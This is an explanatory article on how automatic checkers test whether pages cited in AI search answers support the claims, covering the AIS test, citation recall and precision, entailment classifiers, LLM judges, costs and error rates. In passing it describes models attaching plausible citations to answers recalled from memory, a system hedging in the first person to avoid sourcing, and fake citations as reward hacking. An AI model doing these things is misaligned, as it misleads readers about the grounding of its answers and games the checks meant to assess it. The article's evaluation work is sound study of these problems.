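# Automatic checking of citations in AI search answers

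## What does it mean for a source to support an AI answer?

Citation checking in AI search means testing whether the web pages an AI system cites back up what it has written. Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions with a few paragraphs of prose and some links. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, writes the prose, and the links serve as footnotes that readers can open to check it. Hardly anyone has time to open every link, so researchers have built citation checkers, which are programs that take a claim and a source text and judge whether the text supports the claim. To build a citation checker or evaluate one, you first need a definition of "supports".

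### How a search-backed answer comes about

A search-backed answer is text that a language model writes after a web search, with citations to web pages. According to Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models, the model first determines whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it generates and runs one or more search queries, processes the results, and writes a reply. The software then returns the reply with annotations, each linking a stretch of text to a web address. In Google's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and writes two sentences. One annotation links the first sentence, which says that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final, to an Al Jazeera page. Another links the second sentence, which says that this was Spain's record fourth title, to UEFA's site.

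Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent documentation for Claude models, describes much the same loop, except that the search can repeat, one to three times for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. This excerpt is often too short to show whether the page supports the sentence, so a careful reader still has to open the page. In newer versions, the model also writes code that filters the search results before they reach its context window (the text it can process at one time), so it may have processed only part of a page it cites.

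Systems differ in when they add citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that write a sentence and its citation together from systems that draft the text first and attach sources afterwards. Anthropic's research agent, which runs many searches by itself and writes a long cited report, adds its citations afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a lead agent gives search tasks to subagents and combines their findings, and then a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. A second pass can also change the text. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, which searches for evidence for a finished text and then edits whatever the evidence does not support.

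Neither citing while writing an answer nor citing afterwards is clearly better. Saxena and colleagues compared the two, mostly on one small open model. On a set of short factual claims, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but produced only 27% of the citations it should have, while citing afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. On a set of open-ended questions, citing afterwards scored higher on both.

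### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard for support that they named Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Take a statement *s*, a time *t* and a set of source passages *P*. The statement is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. Put less formally, a page supports a claim if a reader of the page would agree that, according to it, the claim holds. (The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which turn from false to true as the years pass.)

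The meaning of a sentence often depends on its context, and the full definition has to account for this. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", asks how old he was at its release, and gets the reply "he was 25 years old". An evaluator can't check that reply on its own, so they first expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' came out". Linguists call this expanded version an explicature, and the evaluator tests it against the source. If it is unclear what "he" or "it" refers to, the sentence has no clear explicature and cannot pass, whatever the source contains.

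Harrison's age also shows that a source can support a claim it doesn't state. The source passage gives a birth date in February 1943 and a release date in November 1968 but no age, and the claim still counts as supported because a reader can calculate the age from the dates. It is less clear how much a reader may know or assume beyond what is in the source. Suppose a page gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case and do not resolve it.

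The instructions to human raters tend to be strict. Raters first saw the output without its source and judged whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps charitably. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported *all* of the information. They were to answer no if the wording was misleading, context was missing or even one detail was slightly altered.

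The generic hearer is hypothetical, and actual readers disagree. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) adopted the AIS test and had three people judge each of 250 answers. Any two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. Liu and colleagues consider this high agreement, which seems fair for such a fiddly task. But the trained readers still disagreed often enough that a citation checker that differs from one human label is not necessarily wrong.

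### Citation recall and citation precision

The AIS test applies to one claim at a time. To grade whole answers, Liu and colleagues combined verdicts of this kind into two percentages. They used these to audit four AI search engines and found that only about half of the sentences were fully supported. Programs now compute both percentages automatically.

The procedure splits an answer into sentences and drops the few that need no source, which are questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and statements about the speaker. Every statement about the external world needs a source, even if it is obvious ("The sky is blue") or practically impossible to verify, like the guidelines' example about the exact number of breaths LeBron James took in February 2023. Because statements about the speaker are exempt, a system could in principle reduce the number of sentences it must source by hedging in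 the first person, for example by writing "I believe that the moon landing was staged" instead of "The moon landing was staged."

Citation recall is the share of the remaining sentences that have full support from their citations taken together:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that need a source and have full support}}{\text{sentences that need a source}}$$

A sentence counts as unsupported if it has no citation, or if it makes two claims and its sources cover only one. Liu and colleagues accept this coarse standard because they found no clear definition of a single claim.

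Citation precision looks at the links instead. Each citation gives its sentence full support, partial support or none. Partial support counts only if the sentence's citations together support it fully and no single one of them does so alone. The reason is sentences like "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", where one page covers the heart and another the cholesterol. A system that combines two sources in this way has done nothing wrong. With *T*<sub>fs</sub> for the number of fully supporting citations, *T*<sub>ps</sub> for the partial ones that count, and *N* for all citations in the answer:

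$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here is an invented answer about the same football final, with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Cited page | Content of the page | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain won Euro 2024. | A | Match report announcing Spain's victory | Full |
| Spain beat England 2–1, and Mikel Oyarzabal scored the winning goal. | B | List of results, without scorers | Partial |
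| (same sentence) | C | Profile crediting Oyarzabal with the winner, without the score | Partial |
| It was Spain's fourth European title. | D | List of past champions with their number of titles | Full |
| The final drew a record television audience. | E | Ticket information, without viewing figures | None |

The citations fully support three of the four sentences, so recall is 75%. Pages A and D count toward precision on their own, and B and C count because they cover the second sentence only in combination, so precision is four citations out of five, or 80%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two figures into their harmonic mean, which is about 77% here. These scores would be the same if the answer had ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more.

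Small changes to this example can affect precision and recall in unexpected ways. If page C also gave the score, it would support the second sentence alone, so page B would no longer count and precision would fall to 60%, even though the evidence had improved. If the useless link to page E were deleted instead, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 75% and the claim about television audiences would still be unsupported. Audits need both measures because precision alone favors systems that cite sparingly, while recall alone favors systems that attach every page they can find.

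### Support, truth and citation faithfulness

Neither score depends on whether Spain won. If page A falsely reported an English victory and the answer repeated it, the sentence would be fully supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Liu and colleagues also state that "verifiability is not *factuality*".

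A third property concerns how the sentence came about. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. The term is more useful for the causal part alone, that is, for whether the model actually used the page when it wrote the claim, since a model can also use a page and garble it. (Terminology in this field is a mess. Some papers write "faithfulness" for what is plainly support, and the "answer correctness" that human raters scored for Saxena and colleagues is support too.)

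Examples about the capital of Germany show how one of the properties can hold without another. The three cases in which Berlin is simply the capital are based on an example from Wallat and colleagues.

| Claim and citation | Supported? | True? | Page used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin is the capital", taken from a page that states it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Berlin is the capital", recalled from training, with the same page attached afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
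| "Berlin is the capital", recalled from training, with a page about Berlin's nightlife attached | No | Yes | No |
| "Bonn is the capital", copied from a page that is wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Berlin became the capital in 1999", a misreading of a page about the government's move from Bonn that year | No | No | Yes |

An answer copied from a page and an answer recalled from training can be identical, including the link, so a checker given only the claim and the page cannot distinguish them. Nelson Liu told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that it is unclear how often the models rely on the search results and how often they generate their own content.

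Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model produces an answer from memory and then cites a document that seems to fit. They looked for it in Cohere's Command R+, a model built for cited answers, by copying a few words from one of its answers onto the end of a different document and asking the question again. The added words, such as "Emperor penguin", were no evidence for the answer, yet the model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

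*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control run with nothing pasted in, which the original test lacked. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited the article on Ledger. After four words of that answer were pasted into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on a set that drew on the wider web. Differences in the models and scoring rules probably both help explain why these figures are lower than 57%.

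Such numbers measure how easily a few matching words can pull a citation away from a good source. Khan and Bhuyan read them as the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful, but a model that reliably cites the best page would get a perfect score even though it had answered from memory.

Wallat and colleagues call citations added after the writing unfaithful by design. That is true when the system searches for sources only after it has written the answer, but it is too strong for a research agent that gathered its documents before writing. The cited page may well have shaped the agent's sentence, although matching the two afterward doesn't show that it did. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes methods that try to recover this link by tracing a finished sentence back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns.

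Even when a cited page supports a claim, it matters whether the model used that page to write the claim. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents can be so complex that a reader cannot easily confirm support and ends up trusting that the model drew on them. A page that a system picked *because* it agrees with the answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. For example, a model can write down a popular myth from memory, find one of the many pages that repeat it, and get full marks on both recall and precision.

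### Two expectations about citations

Vendors present citations as a reason for trust. Google promises developers in its documentation that showing sources will "build user trust", and Anthropic introduced a citation feature under the heading "Trust by verification". Whether that trust is deserved depends on what people do with the links, and expectations about that differ.

On one account, citations make an answer easier to check. A grader (a person or a program that judges the answer) only has to read the cited pages instead of searching for evidence from scratch. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per cited answer, including the time to rate its fluency and usefulness, and earned a dollar for each. If checking takes so little time and money, people should catch more wrong answers when citations are present.

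The other account starts from the same four minutes, which is much longer than the seconds it takes to read the answer. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that users may not bother to check, especially when a response seems helpful and confident. The links could then make an answer more credible even if nobody follows them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a plausible citation attached to an answer the model gave from memory "a misleading facade of credibility".

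Citations might work as a check for some readers or questions and mostly add credibility for others. If they work as a check, people who see them should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they mostly add credibility, people who see them should accept more answers, both right and wrong.

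## How does an automatic checker decide whether a cited page supports a claim?

Before a citation checker can compare a claim with a page, other software has to work out which text each link belongs to, split that text into claims, fetch the page, and strip out the menus and cookie notices. Each step involves choices that can reverse the verdict even when the answer and the page stay the same.

Here is an invented answer about an invented town, with two links after the second sentence:

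> Brinmouth opened a new ferry terminal in March 2024. It cost €9 million and served 48,000 passengers in June 2025.

One link leads to the harbour authority's passenger figures for 2025. The other leads to a newspaper report on the opening, which gives the month and the cost but no passenger figures for the following year. We will follow the claim about the 48,000 passengers through the pipeline.

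### From an answer to separate claims

First, the software pairs each link with the text it is cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, wrote a parser that does this for long reports without a language model. It recognizes numbered references, footnotes, ordinary links and ranges such as "1-3", merges duplicate addresses, and splits the text into sentences. It also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, because language models often put one reference after several related sentences. The parser would therefore pair both Brinmouth links with both sentences, while a stricter one would pair them only with the second and leave the first without a source.

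The next step splits sentences into claims. Brinmouth's second sentence makes two, one about the cost and one about the passengers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, gave this job to a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, for their audit of the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Under the rules in their prompt, a claim must be specific and checkable, it must follow from the overview, and it must be clear without the surrounding text. The model leaves out opinions and advice. It also keeps attributions. If the overview reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July 2026, then the claim is that Smith said so. (A page that quotes Smith is enough to support that, but it may not be enough to support a flat statement about the law.)

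Following the same prompt, the model rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own, which gives "Brinmouth's new ferry terminal served 48,000 passengers in June 2025". This rewritten claim is the explicature from the AIS test, now written by a program.

Facts can get lost during claim extraction. Xu and colleagues give an example about the 2026 NFL Draft, the event at which American football teams pick new players. The overview names ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters, but the list of extracted claims includes only the last three. The checker will therefore never test the claim about ESPN, and it won't show up as an error either.

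Splitting claims into single facts, or rewriting them to supply missing context, may not improve the verdict. Tang and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *MiniCheck* on ten datasets with human labels. When they split claims and required every fact to pass, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and their own best classifier's fell by 1.4, while the number of checks grew two- to fourfold. Rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and improved none of the checkers. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can guess the missing context, especially if the claim and the document share a subject. For example, if a passage is all about Brinmouth's terminal, it isn't hard to work out what "it" means. They still expect rewriting to matter when a program has to search for the evidence first. Splitting also shows which part of a sentence failed.

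### From a link to passages

Next, the software fetches the page. Xu and colleagues removed headers, footers and menus from each page and converted the main article to plain text. They used a full browser to retry pages that had failed, and they extracted the text of PDFs. They excluded Reddit, YouTube and other social media, which are hard to crawl automatically. For the 262 pages behind paywalls, they had only the visible part, usually the headline and the first paragraphs, so a claim supported only in the hidden part may look unsupported.

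Pages also change, so an overview about the weather or school closings can faithfully summarize a page that has different content by the time the crawler arrives. Xu and colleagues searched for such cases by keyword and excluded them, but they admit that this method misses some and also excludes overviews that should have stayed.

The cleaning could easily remove Brinmouth's passenger figures or their year. If the harbour authority published the figures as an image of a chart, the cleaned text would not include them. If the year appears only in the page header, the cleaned text might contain "June" but not "2025".

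Many checkers then cut the page into passages, because older classifiers accept little text at a time and do worse with longer text. Honovich and colleagues (2022) found in *TRUE* that the three best checkers they tested all did worse once the source exceeded about 200 words. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used 100-word passages from the start in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, partly because people can check them more easily than whole web pages.

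### The entailment classifier

Until a few years ago, nearly all checkers used an entailment classifier to compare a passage with a claim, and many still do. An entailment classifier is a language model that researchers have trained further on pairs of texts labeled by people. The source text is called the premise and the claim is called the hypothesis. The classifier usually labels each pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the hypothesis conflicts with the premise), or neutral (neither). For citations, contradiction and neutral both mean that the page doesn't support the claim.

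The input is a single string of text. For the classifier that Gao and colleagues used, it consists of the word "premise:" and the passage, followed by "hypothesis:" and the claim. The model then assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, and the probability of entailment serves as the score. If a page has passages *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the score of a claim *c* is the highest score that any passage gives it:

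$$s(c) = \max_j \; P(\text{entailment} \mid d_j, c)$$

The checker calls the claim supported if *s*(*c*) exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Here are three passages from the harbour authority's page, with invented scores for the claim about June 2025:

| Passage | Score of the passage alone | Score with the page title in front |
|---|---|---|
| "Our gates count everyone who boards a ferry." | 0.01 | 0.02 |
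| "In May, 41,000 passengers used the new terminal. In June, the number rose to 48,000." | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| "Parking is free for the first 20 minutes." | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the title, the best score is 0.38 and the claim fails, because the passage about May and June doesn't give the year. With the title "Brinmouth harbour: passenger figures 2025" in front, the same passage scores 0.95 and the claim passes. Gao and colleagues sensibly put the title before each passage.

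Tang and colleagues note that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so a middling score like 0.38 is fairly unusual and small shifts in the threshold change few verdicts.

Taking the maximum has a more serious weakness. It assumes that a single passage contains all the evidence. If one passage gave the June total for arrivals and another the total for departures, neither would support the sum. The maximum also gives a long page many chances to pass by accident. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated passages. On a page with 30 of them, the chance that at least one slips through is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%, if the errors are independent. (They won't be entirely, since passages of one page resemble each other.)

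A checker that has split a sentence must combine the scores of its parts. SummaC, a checker for summaries that Honovich and colleagues included in their comparison, splits the source and the summary into sentences, keeps each summary sentence's highest score against any source sentence, and averages those scores. An average can hide a single error. If the scores were 0.98 for Brinmouth's cost, 0.97 for the opening date and 0.03 for the passengers, the average would be 0.66 and the whole answer would pass. Honovich and colleagues suggest taking the minimum instead, though this also rejects more good text.

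### From TRUE to HallOumi

Honovich and colleagues, whose study was not about citations, compared 12 ways of testing whether a text is consistent with a source, using 11 datasets of summaries, dialogues, paraphrases and fact checks. Methods that counted shared words did badly, as one would expect, since "41,000 passengers in June" shares nearly all its words with a page that gives that figure for May. Entailment classifiers did well. So did a method that turns a claim into questions, such as "How many passengers did the terminal serve in June 2025?", answers them from the source, and compares the answers with the claim. This method is more cumbersome than a single classifier because it needs separate models to write the questions, answer them and compare the answers.

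The name TRUE now refers to an entailment classifier from the same line of work, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Citation researchers soon adopted it. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) kept human ratings as the gold standard but concluded that an automatic metric tracked them well enough to guide development. Gao and colleagues built the TRUE classifier into ALCE, the first benchmark for text with citations that other teams could rerun without human raters.

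*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes AttrScore, a system that gives each citation one of three labels instead of a yes or no. A citation is attributable if the page fully supports the statement, contradictory if the two conflict, and extrapolatory if the page has too little information to decide. In one of the paper's examples, an answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% but cited a page that gave 3.81%, so the citation is contradictory. A citation for an answer about Californian petrol prices is extrapolatory if the page doesn't give the Californian price. Separating the two errors helps whoever has to fix them, since the unemployment answer needs a different number and the petrol answer needs a different page.

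Little training data existed for such labels, so Yue and colleagues made their own from old question-answering datasets. They started with a question like "Which apostle had a thorn in his side?", the correct answer (Paul), and a Wikipedia passage that supports it. To make a contradiction, they replaced Paul with Phillip in the answer or with John in the passage. To make an extrapolatory case, they replaced the passage with one found by keyword search, in this case the article on the Old English letter "thorn". They trained smaller models on these examples and also tried prompting ChatGPT and GPT-4 with definitions of the errors.

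Tang and colleagues thought such data was too easy. Real errors tend to be in one detail of a long sentence, and the evidence is often spread over several sentences of the page. So they had GPT-4 write documents in which no single sentence is enough to support the claim. For the Brinmouth claim, GPT-4 might write "June 2025 was the terminal's busiest month" and "In its busiest month, the terminal served 48,000 passengers" and work both into an article that supports the claim. GPT-4 then writes a version of the article without one of the sentences, and this version doesn't support the claim. The two articles look nearly the same, so a model can't rely on matching words to label both correctly.

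Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck on 14,000 examples of this kind and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Its largest version had only 770 million parameters but came close to GPT-4's accuracy on their benchmark. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared TRUE, AttrScore and MiniCheck on three datasets and chose MiniCheck for questions about research papers, but the older classifier TRUE for Google search questions and summaries of government reports.

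MiniCheck returns only a score, so a user who sees 0.04 next to a long sentence has to find the error without help. HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Oumi released in 2025, checks an answer piece by piece and returns a verdict with a confidence score, the relevant source sentences, and a short explanation. Oumi also published a classifier version that outputs only the score.

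### Citation recall and precision by machine

A verdict on one claim is not yet a grade for an answer. ALCE computes citation recall and citation precision much as Liu and colleagues' human raters did, with the entailment classifier in place of the raters. It works on whole sentences and doesn't split or rewrite them. Write *φ*(*text*, *s*) for the classifier's verdict on whether a text supports a sentence *s*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The procedure is:

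1. Join all passages that the sentence cites and run the classifier on the joined text. Recall is 1 if *φ* is 1, and 0 if *φ* is 0 or the sentence has no citation.
2. If recall is 0, give every citation in the sentence a precision of 0.
3. Otherwise, test each citation by itself. A citation that supports the sentence alone has a precision of 1.
4. If a citation does not support the sentence alone, remove it and test the remaining ones together. If they still support the sentence, the citation was useless and gets 0. If they no longer do, it gets 1.
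5. Average recall over all sentences and precision over all citations.

In symbols, a citation *c* from the set *C* is useless if and only if

$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

Suppose the sentence about Brinmouth's €9 million and 48,000 passengers also has a third link, to a ferry timetable. The three pages together support the sentence, so recall is 1. Precision goes as follows:

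| Citation | Enough alone? | Other two enough without it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report (cost) | No | No | 1 |
| Harbour authority (passengers) | No | No | 1 |
| Ferry timetable (neither) | No | Yes | 0 |

The sentence scores two out of three, or 67%, which is what a human rater would say as well.

If a council press release that also gives the cost replaces the timetable, the evidence improves but precision drops to 33%. The newspaper report is not enough alone, and the other two pages support the sentence without it, so it scores 0. The press release scores 0 for the same reason, since the newspaper report covers the cost. The algorithm discards both because each makes the other redundant, even though deleting both would leave the sentence unsupported. Liu and colleagues' rule for human raters would give 100% here, because it counts partial support from every page when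 no single page is enough.

Gao and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. They had no model that could recognize partial support, and when they prompted ChatGPT to do it, the results were poor. They also didn't mean to penalize all redundancy, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may welcome it. If two pages each support a whole sentence, both count. ALCE penalizes an overlapping page only if it doesn't support the whole sentence by itself. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related problem, in which one page supports the whole sentence, a second supports half of it, and ALCE counts the second as redundant although it is a reasonable citation.

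*ALiiCE* also notes that the joined passages can be longer than the classifier accepts, so the software may cut off the part that contains the evidence. Gao and colleagues limited this risk by allowing at most three citations of 100 words each, but the risk is greater with whole web pages.

High scores on citation recall and precision are also easy to get. When Gao and colleagues used the text of the top search result as the answer and cited that result as the source, both scores were 99.4%. They therefore score answers for fluency and correctness as well, and the copied passages did badly on those.

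### Language models as judges

Most recent audits instead use an LLM judge, a general language model with a prompt that explains the task. The judge needs no special training data, can process whole pages, and can use any labels the prompt defines. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels ("supportive", "insufficient", "contradictory" and "irrelevant") where AttrScore used three. The four labels distinguish a page that has part of the evidence from a page on the wrong subject.

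Xu and colleagues' prompt is a good example of current practice. It gives the judge a numbered list of claims from one AI Overview, the full text of every page that the overview cites, and the short passages that Google highlights in its links. The judge then picks one of five labels for each claim:

- Clear, if a page directly supports the claim.
- Vague, if the pages support it only in broader or less precise terms.
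- Ambiguous, if the pages contradict each other.
- Incorrect, if they contradict the claim.
- Omitted, if they do not mention it.

The prompt has one worked example per label and a warning, marked as critical, about numbers and dates. If a page lists 41,000 passengers in May and 48,000 in June, and the claim swaps them, the judge must answer "incorrect" even though both numbers appear on the page. For every claim, the judge returns the label, a confidence between 0 and 1, the pages it relied on, a quotation and a brief explanation. The model writes down the confidence number because the prompt asks for one, so it is not a probability like the classifier's.

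In this format, the model writes the explanation after the label. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can justify the label but can't have shaped it. That matters less for Grok 4.1 Fast, which Xu and colleagues ran in its reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem before it writes the reply. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses an LLM judge to reward a research agent during training, also asks for the rating before the analysis.

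The wording of a prompt can change the definition of support. In Zhu and colleagues' prompt, a statement is "fully supported" if the source supports *most* of its information, and "partially supported" if the source supports more than half and a small part is missing or contradicted. Human raters in the AIS test, by contrast, had to reject a statement if a single detail was altered. Under Zhu and colleagues' prompt, a sentence with four correct details and one wrong number probably counts as partially supported. It would then score 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision, because the page is relevant. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.67 out of 1.

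### How the design changes the verdict

The three designs from 2026 differ in almost everything that a checker's designer can choose:

| | Xu and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text under test | Single claims, rewritten to stand alone | Sentences | Stretches of text that the agent marks as cited |
| Source text | Full pages plus highlighted passages | Fetched pages | Snippets that the agent retrieved |
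| Several sources | All pages of the overview together | Each page separately | Cited snippets joined |
| Verdict | Five labels, later grouped into two | Yes or no | Full, partial or no support |

Because of these differences, the two Brinmouth sentences with their original two links get very different grades, even if no checker makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues' method finds three claims (opening, cost, passengers), and the two pages together support all three, so the answer scores 100%. ALCE gives the first sentence a recall of 0, because it has no link of its own, and the second a recall of 1, for an average of 50%. Onweller and colleagues' parser also applies both links to the first sentence, which makes four pairs of sentence and page. The newspaper report supports the sentence about the opening. The other three pairs fail, because the harbour authority's page doesn't give the opening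 date and neither page covers both the cost and the passengers, so the answer scores 25%.

All of these numbers are correct. The 100% means that the evidence is somewhere among the cited pages, but because this method pools the pages, it would give the same result even if every link were attached to the wrong sentence. The 25% comes closest to what happens when a reader clicks one link and expects to find support for the whole sentence there. It also penalizes a system for combining sources, a penalty that Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided. Extending links backwards gives the sentence about the opening a source, but it also treats the harbour authority's page as the source for a claim it may never have been meant to support.

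A checker that pools sources also needs a way to handle disagreement between them. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the overview dates Dan Levy's film "Good Grief" to 2024. Netflix gives the same year, but The Hollywood Reporter gives 2023. Their judge labels the claim ambiguous, and they count it as inconsistent with its sources. Under the maximum rule of the entailment classifiers, the Netflix page alone would be enough for the claim to pass.

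The amount of source text given to the judge can change its verdict. Given only the highlighted words "In June, the number rose to 48,000", a careful judge would have to reject the Brinmouth claim, because they don't include the year or the terminal. The full page includes both, but it also contains many other numbers that the judge could confuse. It may also contain evidence that the model never processed when it wrote the sentence, which matters for citation faithfulness but not for support.

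Graded labels postpone hard decisions about borderline claims until someone turns the labels into a percentage. Xu and colleagues count "vague" as consistent. Their prompt illustrates the label with the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera and a page that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". By the AIS standard, that page does not support the claim. About 4% of the claims in their audit are labeled "vague", and counting these as failures would have raised the share of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 15.4%. Onweller and colleagues instead use a yes-or-no judge and treat every uncertain case as a failure.

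### What a check costs

Answers require many checks because they contain so many facts. Tang and colleagues mention biographies of 110 to 150 words that break down into 26 to 41 facts. Checking each fact against five documents would take 130 to 205 checks per biography.

In 2024, small classifiers could check claims against documents for much less money than large language models such as GPT-4. Tang and colleagues spent $0.24 on rented computing time to run MiniCheck on about 13,000 pairs of claims and documents, compared with $107 for GPT-4 and $165 for Claude 3 Opus. At their rate of $0.80 per hour for a graphics processor, $0.24 buys 18 minutes, or about 12 checks per second. Splitting the claims into parts first roughly doubled the cost of GPT-4, to $212. But a larger classifier, the 11-billion-parameter TRUE model, cost $7.39 on the same test, more than the $4.75 for GPT-3.5.

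Those prices are out of date, and people now use judges differently. Tang and colleagues paid for a separate call for every pair. Xu and colleagues put a whole overview into one prompt, with an average of 13 claims and around eight cited pages, so they pay for the text of the pages once instead of 13 times. If the pages come to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a provider charges 20 cents per million input tokens, the input for one overview costs about a quarter of a cent. MiniCheck would need about 100 checks to cover every combination of claim and page. At its 2024 rate, those would cost just under a fifth of a cent, or more if it cuts the pages into passages. On these assumptions, most of the 400-fold gap in cost is gone.

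The judge's output adds cost and time. A classifier returns one number per pair, while a judge has to write a label, a quotation and an explanation for each of the 13 claims, and a reasoning model writes its working before that. This hardly matters for an overnight audit, but it matters more for a training run or a search engine that checks an answer before the user sees it. Zhu and colleagues' agent wrote 71,680 reports during training, and the judge had to rate the citations in each one claim by claim. For the judge, they used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

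## How often are the checkers wrong?

Researchers test a citation checker by running it on claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported and counting how often its verdicts differ from the labels. On LLM-AggreFact, a large collection of such claims, the best checkers of 2026 score just under 80% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. GPT-4 scored about 75% in 2024. The checkers' mistakes explain only part of the shortfall from 100%, because some labels are wrong and others are a matter of opinion.

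### Counting the errors

Suppose people label 100 claims and a checker then judges the same claims:

| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| People: unsupported | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The checker is too strict in 8 cases and too lenient in 6. Papers summarize such counts with five measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts (72 of 80, or 90%).
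- Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (14 of 20, or 70%).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (80%).
- Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one per label. The F1 score of a label is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the checker's verdicts with that label are right, and how many of the claims with that label it finds. Here the scores are 0.91 and 0.67, so macro-F1 is 0.79, or 79%.
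- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement (0.86) and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement that chance alone would produce (0.67). Here kappa is 0.58.

Plain accuracy is 86% in this example, but a program that accepts everything would get 80%, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a real case, a judge that checks whether a cited work exists. The judge's pipeline classified 48 of 50 hand-checked citations correctly (96%), but 44 of the 50 were real, so answering "real" every time would have scored 88%.

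### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) merged seven sets of human labels into one test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. After training on 13,000 examples, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of about 80%. A 3-billion-parameter model from Yue and colleagues did at least as well after the same training.

Without such training, the GPT models were mostly too lenient. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verdict without letting it reason first, it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims from Liu and colleagues' audit of AI search engines and rejected only 7% of the supported ones. When it could reason first, it accepted 39% of the unsupported claims but rejected 17% of the supported ones. Changes to GPT-3.5's prompt also mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

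LLM-AggreFact, which comes from *MiniCheck*, is much larger, with about 29,000 test examples. It now combines 11 datasets covering summaries of news and meetings, answers from chatbots and search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their sources. Its errors are real mistakes made by models or people rather than planted ones. Checkers in its public ranking are not tuned to the individual datasets, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

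GPT-4's average balanced accuracy was 75.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck later reached 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that scores 78.1% when it writes out its reasoning before the verdict and 57.5% when it doesn't. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 79.5%, level with the best published checkers in November 2026. The top score has risen by about four points since GPT-4's result, and competitive checkers have become much smaller.

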